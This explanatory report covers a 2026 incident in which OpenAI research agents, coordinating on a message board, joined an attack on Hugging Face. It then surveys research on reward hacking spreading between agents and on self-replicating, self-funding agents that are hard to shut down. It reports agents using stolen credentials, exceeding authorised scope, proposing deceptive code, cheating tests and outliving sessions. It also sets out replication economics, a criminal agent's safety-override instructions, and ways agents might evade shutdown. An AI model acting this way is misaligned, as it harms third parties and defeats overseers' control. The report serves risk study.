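Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Agents could have more than one reason, and 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 more broadly in shared machines or credentials, while 21 wanted to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do, but many agents were interested in both solutions and the scorer.

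The figure of 66 is some of the best evidence so far for the premise that agents gain from resources. Many of these agents wanted access before they had a specific use for it, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. One wrote that gaining general capabilities could be useful to its peers. But their goal was still to pass the test, and nobody has shown that they wanted resources for anything else.

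The help the agents gave one another is harder to explain this way. Some ended their own runs early, or risked breaking them, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. An agent that cared only about its own score should usually have refused. Many of these agents believed that seeing the flag had already disqualified them, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that training also contributed, because it had rewarded models for working together through an official tool. They may have continued to collaborate in situations where they had no permission to do so.

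Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

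### What shutdown took

The attack on Hugging Face faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. When Hugging Face withdrew access the next day, some remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One decided to wait, and another posted on the board that it had lost access.

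Stopping the activity inside OpenAI took much longer. After the first shutdowns on 19 July, responders had to find and remove what the agents had set up. In the early hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of software containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted the 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and began to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

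OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down everything running on this family of research models and locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been handling a small amount of traffic. This was ten days after the first runs had stopped and six days after OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family.

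OpenAI does not report that this last version did anything harmful or tried to stay hidden. A company that trains many versions of a model can lose track of one. But the responders needed ten days to find every copy, even though they owned the machines and had the authority to turn everything off.

The incident also led OpenAI to pause some of its training while it tested and strengthened its security. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

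### The limits of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice with more data. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for their analysis.

Almost everything the researchers studied dates from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the May notes, the break-in at OpenAI that followed the attack on Hugging Face, the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings and the shutdown. The researchers did not see that account before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the researchers report that it removed nothing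 important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

The researchers had no access to the main research model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions to find out what had prompted its behaviour. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words). The researchers could read only a small fraction themselves, and they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that had taken part in the attack.

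The researchers took some time to notice errors that this model made. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

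The main counts are more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives. To test how complete their data was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They have no comparable check on what the agents wanted, and the short visit left other gaps. Several people have since called for more independent investigations of such incidents.

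### How cheating spreads between agents

The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a way in worked. The inquiry cannot determine whether the others were following an example or had only learned of a useful method. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the influence of example directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

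The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, and 4% when the record contained only honest work. When Vaid added a sentence telling agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and without this sentence, 4 cheated.

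Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the other agents could still see the rejected work, and 34% of them cheated. In another, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Copying therefore depends both on approval and on seeing a method that works.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. After the first round 11% of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated.

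Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case. The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

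As in the Hugging Face incident, agents in these experiments had a task they could not pass honestly and saw others break the rules. The cheating was far milder, because writing code to satisfy a faulty test harms nobody outside the exercise. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results make it more likely that the message board changed how agents behaved, but they do not show how many of the 700 agents would have attacked another company by themselves.

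### A faulty test, cheating at scale or a step towards takeover?

The mildest interpretation is that the test itself largely caused the incident. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, told agents to hack and given them many tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public products.

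This is good evidence that such an attack is much less likely in ordinary use. But the first notes and the first attempts to get online came from agents working with spreadsheets and protein data, not from agents that OpenAI had told to hack. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and one agent was enough to find the credentials. The problem is also not confined to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its models hacked real systems during testing.

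OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking by agents that were unusually persistent and influenced each other. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned ways of solving hard tasks had caused it. The training records support this conclusion. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sometimes earned rewards for what they achieved that way. OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the early incidents in training and the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

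In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the incident with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She writes that next to those, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and makes clear that this is her personal view.

She argues that agents had become more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive in a short time, and that another jump of the same size might lead them to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expects leading agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Such agents could then recruit newer models and weaken monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. By the time they controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its systems too.

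Cotra's 50% is an impression of how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability, and the remaining steps may be harder than those already taken. She notes that the July agents hardly tried to hide from people. They also often coordinated badly, although Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raises the worry that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than humans. The July agents were certainly fast, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause.

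The incident did not come close to a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face ended the attack within days and OpenAI had regained control of its systems by the end of the month, so the incident was probably still a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. However, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had committed them.

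The strongest evidence for Cotra's concern is that the agents' projects outlasted the agents that started them. The agent that posted the first request for help had little budget left, so it wrote up its findings and passed them to a new agent with the same task and far more time. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others.

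## Could an agent pay for itself and copy itself outside any company?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them by switching the machines off. An agent outside any company would have to pay for or steal compute. METR examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024).

### METR's model of 2024

In METR's threat model, a capable AI model first leaves its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on those weights then obtain compute and copy themselves. They avoid shutdown, perhaps by spreading across many hidden groups of machines, and eventually there are enough of them to cause large-scale harm.

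METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents paying for themselves and multiplying outside any company. Its example of income was email fraud in which criminals pose as a firm's executives or suppliers. If rogue agents captured 5% of that market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought the agents could multiply until they did as much work as thousands or even millions of people. The 5% is an assumption, though, and existing criminals would compete for the same victims.

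When METR published the model, it noted that it was not currently prioritising this threat. The lower priority was reasonable because every step has to succeed, and human criminals with the same weights could do much of the same harm sooner. An agent inside an AI company also starts with chips and credentials within reach, and METR's 2026 assessment of four companies covered that situation.

The biggest change since 2024 is in open-weight models, which anyone can download. METR's first step is already complete for these models, and some that fit on a single chip can now do things that the best closed models of 2025 could not. Agents also have more ways to pay. According to *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026), agents had completed over 140 million payments on blockchains (shared public ledgers) by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or about 31 cents each. This shows that agents can spend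 small sums, but it doesn't show that they can earn enough to pay for themselves.

### What one copy has to earn

Suppose one copy of an agent needs one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A100s have mostly rented for between $1 and $4 an hour in recent years. At $2 an hour, the copy costs $48 a day, or about $17,500 a year. If it earns less than that, it eventually runs out of money.

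If it earns more, the surplus can pay for further copies. Suppose the copies pool their money and start a new one whenever they have saved a week's rent as a reserve for it. If each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c, their number grows every day by the fraction

g = (r − c) / 7c

A copy that earns $60 a day has $12 left over and needs 28 days to save the $336 for another copy. The group therefore grows by about 3.6% a day and doubles in about 20 days. If each copy earns $96 a day, the group doubles in about five days.

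The next table applies the same rule to models of other sizes, assuming that a large model needs eight A100s and that four copies of a model with 9 billion parameters can share one A100.

| Model | Daily rent per copy | Daily income to double in 20 days | Daily income to double in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, eight chips | $384 | $480 | $768 |
| 27 billion parameters, one chip | $48 | $60 | $96 |
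| 9 billion parameters, a quarter of a chip | $12 | $15 | $24 |

An agent's growth depends on the ratio of its income to its rent, so a small model can multiply as fast as a large one on far less money. But a small model will probably also earn less, so switching to one speeds up an agent's growth only if its income falls by a smaller proportion than its rent.

Losses also matter. If providers close 5% of the accounts every day and the reserves in them are lost, a group whose copies earn $60 each will shrink even though every copy makes a profit.

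At about $2 an hour per chip, the income of $200 million a year in METR's fraud example would be enough to rent about 11,400 A100s around the clock, and one chip can often run several agents at once.

### Agents as shopkeepers

The best-known test of whether agents can earn money is Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But in some runs, every model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and rarely recovered.

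The second version covers a simulated year and also starts the agent with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. That is a gain of about $21 a day, less than half the daily rent of one A100. Andon Labs found that the model had promised a customer a refund and then deliberately kept the money.

That comparison is rough. A single vending machine limits what any shopkeeper can earn, and an agent running several businesses might earn more. But Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model that needs much more hardware than one A100, and a model small enough to run on one would probably have earned less.

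Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real office shop in Project Vend, where it lost money at first. For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop a newer model, better tools for tracking customers and stock, and a second agent as chief executive. The shop then mostly stopped losing money in Anthropic's offices, but not at the *Wall Street Journal*. The chief executive contributed little, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

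Project Vend is better evidence than a simulation because real customers tried to talk the agent into bad deals, as they would with any business that gives in easily. But the agent was still far from independent, since people provided the premises and starting money and restocked the shelves.

### Crypto agents that may not trade

Trading in cryptocurrency might suit an agent better, since it requires no physical stock or bank account. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) looked for agents that trade this way. They started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and chose ten investment agents for closer study.

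Of the ten, only three actively traded pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to wherever they earned more interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The researchers could see the transactions of the four that had public addresses, but even for these they could not tell whether software or a person had started each transaction.

Yu and his co-authors chose mainly large projects of different types, so the ten are not a representative sample, and their data end in November 2025. Still, developers of ElizaOS, one of the two leading systems for building such agents, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. (An LLM is a large language model.)

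Some of these projects raised money by selling tokens to speculators. The researchers found that 11 agents' treasuries had paper gains of more than $30 million, while holders of the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. AIXBT, an agent that gives investment advice, had 421,080 token holders but managed only $3,393. An agent can therefore attract money without trading well. This source of money may not last, however, because the tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks.

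Agents have traded more real money since then. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes agents running on an open-weight model that traded 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. The system called the model 7.5 million times, or about 100 times per account per day. In July, the American broker Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agent trading accounts holding more than $100 million. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cautions that these figures show adoption, not that the agents choose good trades.

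People supplied the money in both cases. The Robinhood accounts held about $1,000 each on average, and an agent with $1,000 would have to earn a 4.8% return every day to pay for one A100. Counts of agents can also be misleading. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry for agents on several blockchains, found a substantial gap between the number of registrations and the number of agents in genuine use.

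### Spore.fun

In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, each agent issued its own token, and agents that raised enough money could create offspring with altered traits. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, cite it as an example of agents that hold their own wallets and pay for their own inference, the computation that produces a model's answers. They add that no human can intervene to stop such agents, because the agents run on protected hardware.

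The Spore.fun experiment is the closest precedent for an agent that pays for itself and copies itself. But people wrote its rules and started the first agents, and token buyers supplied the money. Hu and Long describe the experiment only briefly, in a design project about agents that carry out dead people's wishes, so their account is weak evidence of how well the agents supported themselves.

An agent can sometimes multiply without copying a model. Hu and Long point out that some services already sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent that relies on such a service can start a second agent by giving it instructions and some money. For light use, this is much cheaper than renting a whole chip, but both agents stop working if the service refuses to serve them.

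*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an IC3 survey, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that could come from combining crypto and AI. It leaves the question of which of these threats are realistic to further research.

### Tests of copying

Self-replication means an AI system sets up another working copy of itself. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided this into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on other compute, and keeping the copy running there for a long time. Their test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

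RepliBench tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so an agent with only a 7% chance on each independent attempt would pass about half the time. The models had the most trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running.

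RepliBench tested the parts of the process one at a time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a full round of copying. An agent had to break into a vulnerable machine, install a model's weights on it, along with the software that turned the model into an agent, and start the copy.

| Model running the agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
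| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6–19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

In this test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 installed the weights of a Qwen model instead of their own, which are closed. That Qwen copy would then have to make the next one, and Qwen succeeds less often. Claude's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it could start a chain of copies, not how quickly the chain would grow.

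Air and colleagues did find that a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. At a 33% success rate, each copy must try more than three suitable targets on average for the number of copies to grow. A suitable target has to be vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. In this test, Qwen3.6-27B needed an A100 GPU, which few offices or homes have.

### Worms that carry a model

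An agent that copies itself onto stolen machines pays no rent, so it does not need to break even. Its growth depends on how many suitable machines it can reach and how long each copy runs before somebody removes it.

In June 2026, researchers presented a prototype worm driven by an AI model. Scientific American reports that they used a model anyone can download and kept the worm in an isolated virtual environment. It spread much more slowly than the Slammer worm, which needed only minutes. According to Gizmodo, the AI-driven worm took about five days to infect half of the devices in the test network because it had to examine each machine for a way in.

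Five days gives people time to respond. But Slammer relied on a single flaw that one patch could close, while the AI worm looks for different weaknesses in different machines. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that the researchers had deliberately made the targets vulnerable, and that companies' monitoring and other defences could change the outcome dramatically.

On 12 October, Anthropic warned about self-replication on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, wrote that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model that spread this way would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

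In tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials.

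Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that those results are an upper bound, because the devices lacked a protection that could have kept the model out. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Anthropic also bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Saxton reports that it produced 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 English words. If one round of copying took 100,000 tokens, the boxes would need three days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a small replicator might take days to double. Even so, a population that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month if nobody removed copies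 and devices did not run out.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast is for the simplified tests, and a model that matches GLM-5.2 on them could still fail against devices with ordinary protection. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Criminals have controlled large networks of infected household devices for years. Unlike those networks, a replicator that carried its own model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices and would not need a criminal to send it instructions.

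### The cryptomining agent of October 2026

On 21 October the security company Symantec described an AI agent that criminals had built to take over computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. The agent resembles a rogue replicator in some respects, but human operators set its goals.

Symantec had put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI model. In the summer of 2026, the agent's operators sent the decoy their full set of instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they had supplied about 74 tools and allowed the agent up to 100,000 actions without human approval. At ten seconds per action, using all of them would take more than 11 days.

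The operators had also written instructions to override the safety training of commercial models. In one part, which they called "Skynet" mode, they told the model to keep finding and infecting new targets and installing mining software without asking permission (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). This case is quite different from ROME's, since nobody had asked ROME to mine anything.

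The decoy did not run the operators' tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not how well it would have worked. Its findings do not show how many machines the agent took over elsewhere or whether the mining made money. The agent was not designed to copy a model. It used models that other people had left open to the internet, and those people paid for the computing.

Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed model servers in more than 130 countries. An agent that had escaped its developer could use them too, although many may run models too weak to plan an attack.

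### Has anyone combined the parts?

Researchers have shown that models can set up working copies of an open-weight model on vulnerable machines, and that those copies can make further copies. Agents have also held money and paid for their own inference. The evidence that they can earn enough to cover their running costs is much weaker. The clearest profits come from a simulation, and in the real cases most of the money came from people who funded the agents or speculated on their tokens.

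Outside controlled tests, no agent is known to have covered its own costs, used the surplus to copy its model, and kept the copies running while people tried to remove them. Sourbut, who also worked on RepliBench, still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026.

The separate results also come from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 did well both at running a shop and at starting copies, but it could not leave Anthropic without stealing its own weights. The models that anyone can download and run on one chip are less capable. They would probably find it easier to steal computing power than to earn the money for it, since an agent on stolen machines needs no income. Their ability to copy themselves is improving fast. In May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts at a test that GPT-5, released nine months earlier, had always failed.

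## Why is it hard to stop an agent once it has been noticed?

To stop an agent completely, people have to find every copy of it, have the legal authority and technical means to act, be able to undo what it has done, and be able to cope without it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the agent or some of its effects will remain. Each condition becomes harder to meet the longer the agent has been running.

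### Finding every copy

A clean-up that misses one copy may only postpone the problem. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy of an agent, independently of the others. With ten copies, they find them all about 90% of the time. With 500 copies, they find them all less than 1% of the time and miss five on average. If the number of copies doubles every three days, one missed copy can become 500 again in about four weeks.

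Real copies have things in common, which can make them easier or harder to find. If they all contact the same address, investigators who recognise one can search for the rest, making a complete clean-up much more likely than calculated. But investigators may miss every copy if all of them run somewhere the search doesn't cover.

Besides running copies, investigators have to look for stored weights, which somebody can use to restart the agent, and for leftover credentials or notes, which can help a different agent carry on, as happened inside OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version of the models involved, even on its own machines. If an agent had spread over several companies, investigators would have to rely on other firms' records, which those firms delete after a time. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and the search begins on day 40, the logs for the first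 ten days are gone, and the agent may have set up its spare copies during that time.

### Who may order a stop?

A company can usually shut down an agent on its own servers without asking anyone. To shut one down on someone else's machines, it needs the owner's cooperation or an order from a court or regulator. The defenders against the Conficker worm faced this problem when some national registries refused to block domain names without a court order.

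National market surveillance authorities in the European Union share enforcement of the AI Act with the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it less clear whether the national authorities or the AI Office are responsible, which could delay intervention. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it, so perhaps none of them knows enough to answer for what it does. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that does not necessarily include agents. The EU has also postponed those obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

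The later an agent is detected, the more legal orders investigators need. Suppose an agent has moved through providers in three countries, each order takes a week, and investigators learn of each provider only from the previous one's records. They need three weeks to reach the last provider. In that time, copies that double every three days multiply 128-fold.

### Companies without a human owner

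An order also works only if someone obeys it, normally the agent's owner or operator. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that software could do business with its own money and that American company law could give it a legal form with no owner.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the method. A founder creates a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member (owner). The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to follow the software's decisions, transfers the software and its machines to the company, and resigns. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but nobody inside it can overrule the software.

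The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition does not override the statute's working rules, which describe situations in which an LLC without members does not dissolve.

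Bayern adds that the result would hold even if this argument failed, because an LLC can have powerless members. Two LLCs could own each other. Or a founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to promise to vote no. No change could then pass, because at most 980 members could vote yes. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company, but they rarely do. Only one American state would have to accept such an arrangement, since the others generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

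Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that the method could work and finds it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that software-controlled companies would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them and they do not fear capture. Operating through a company would also let software hide what it is from the people it trades with. LoPucki thinks governments could do little about this, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if the rules tighten.

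LoPucki was too optimistic about the software of the time, suggesting that programs as sophisticated as those that had won at Go and *Jeopardy!* could run profitable businesses. Seven years after the article, Claude was still losing money on an office shop. The point about concealment has held up better. Operating agreements are usually private, so an official may be unable to tell an ownerless company from an ordinary one.

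Bayern acknowledges that regulators could still prohibit an ownerless company's activities and that the state could seek to dissolve it. Dissolution would take away the company's contracts and property rights but would not by itself stop a program running on a server. An agent could also get most of the benefits of an ownerless company from a person who lets it act in their name, so the dispute over ownerless LLCs matters less for control than it first appears.

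The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, including enacted laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. These laws may not cover Bayern's arrangement, because there the company is the legal person and the software only directs it. Another approach would be to assign the agent a new owner, who would at least have a clear right to switch it off. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that property law can already reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace the original owner, although AI that copies itself complicates those rules.

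Delaware is considering a legal form for companies run by AI that would require each to have a human or corporate member. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. Its one member would have to keep it adequately funded, and the company would have to log its activities. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. Both writers are promoting the plan. Nay heads the firm leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

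The plan would limit the member's liability for what the agent does. An owner who does not pay for the harm has less reason to halt a profitable business. Critics have focused on this protection. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considers it too generous, and that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee has demanded documents. Jenkins (2026), on a blog for corporate lawyers, wonders why anyone would want to create such an entity. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, the draft would also exempt many of the records that regulators receive from public disclosure. Legislators had not yet introduced the draft as of 19 November, and it would give officials power only over companies that apply to take part.

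### "Unstoppable" agents

A person with full legal authority to stop an agent may still lack the technical means. The IC3 survey of crypto and AI by Allen and colleagues calls agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its sandbox and copy itself. Three technologies could make such an agent harder to stop.

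A bank can refuse a customer's payment, but an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency does not need a bank. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can sign a payment, and the network processes it whether the signer is a person or a program. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes ready-made tools, such as Coinbase's AgentKit, that developers can already use to give agents wallets.

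An agent can use its money to buy computing power from sellers who don't check who is buying. In some networks, people rent out their own chips for cryptocurrency. Hu and Long call this "permissionless compute", because anyone, even a program, can buy it without an account or the consent of any company or government.

Finally, the agent could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that the machine's operating system cannot read the memory inside it, and that outsiders can check which program is running there. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection on rented machines. But it also prevents a host who suspects a program from looking inside it or quietly changing what it does.

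The sealed environment protects a program from spying and tampering, but the host can still unplug the machine. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about wallets, which some companies advertise as making agents autonomous. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on what a system perceives and learns, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since administrators can switch off their servers. A wallet adds neither, because it only lets an agent make payments without a person's approval.

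Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, likewise observe that agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power. But they think agents could soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation.

Switching off the servers works if people know which ones to switch off. If an agent has copies on 200 machines belonging to 200 owners, each owner can stop only one copy. An owner who cannot see inside a sealed program may not know that it is the agent. The group of copies would then be "unstoppable", although any one of them would be easy to stop. According to the survey, models could not yet copy themselves onto outside machines, but they have since done so in an experiment with deliberately vulnerable machines.

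### Undoing the effects

After the agent stops, people still have to deal with what it has done. Nobody can take back leaked data, and money may be impossible to recover too. Payments on a blockchain are final by design, as Allen and colleagues point out, whereas an ordinary payment company can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

Delay can make reversible damage permanent. If an agent altered a firm's data and the firm took 54 days to notice, as long as OpenAI took to record the Medicare break-in, backups going back only 30 days would all contain the altered version. If 200 employees have edited the same files since the agent did, restoring an older copy would also remove their work, so the firm may accept some of the damage.

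### When people cannot afford to stop

People who can stop a system may decide not to because they have come to depend on it. Suppose a firm suspects that its agent will cause $5 million of damage. While employees still know how to do the agent's work, stopping it costs $20,000, so it makes sense to stop if there is more than a 0.4% chance that the suspicion is right. Two years later those employees have left and stopping costs $2 million, so the chance would have to be more than 40%. A warning that would have led the firm to stop the agent in its first month may no longer be enough, even if everyone involved is sensible and well informed.

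*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, most people lose their bargaining power as workers and the wages they spend as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

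This process can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their competitors, so they either give it up or lose business. People could try to protect their position politically, but the firms that gain from AI can spend some of their profits on political influence too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would coordinate in time, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. People stay rich but lose influence in the milder version, while in the worse one AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

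*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models part of this argument mathematically. In the model, AI's gains from cooperating with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. The paper compares people's position to that of American mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Laws that guarantee people a share would help only if someone enforced them, and if the enforcer is an AI system, whether they help depends on whether that system cares about people.

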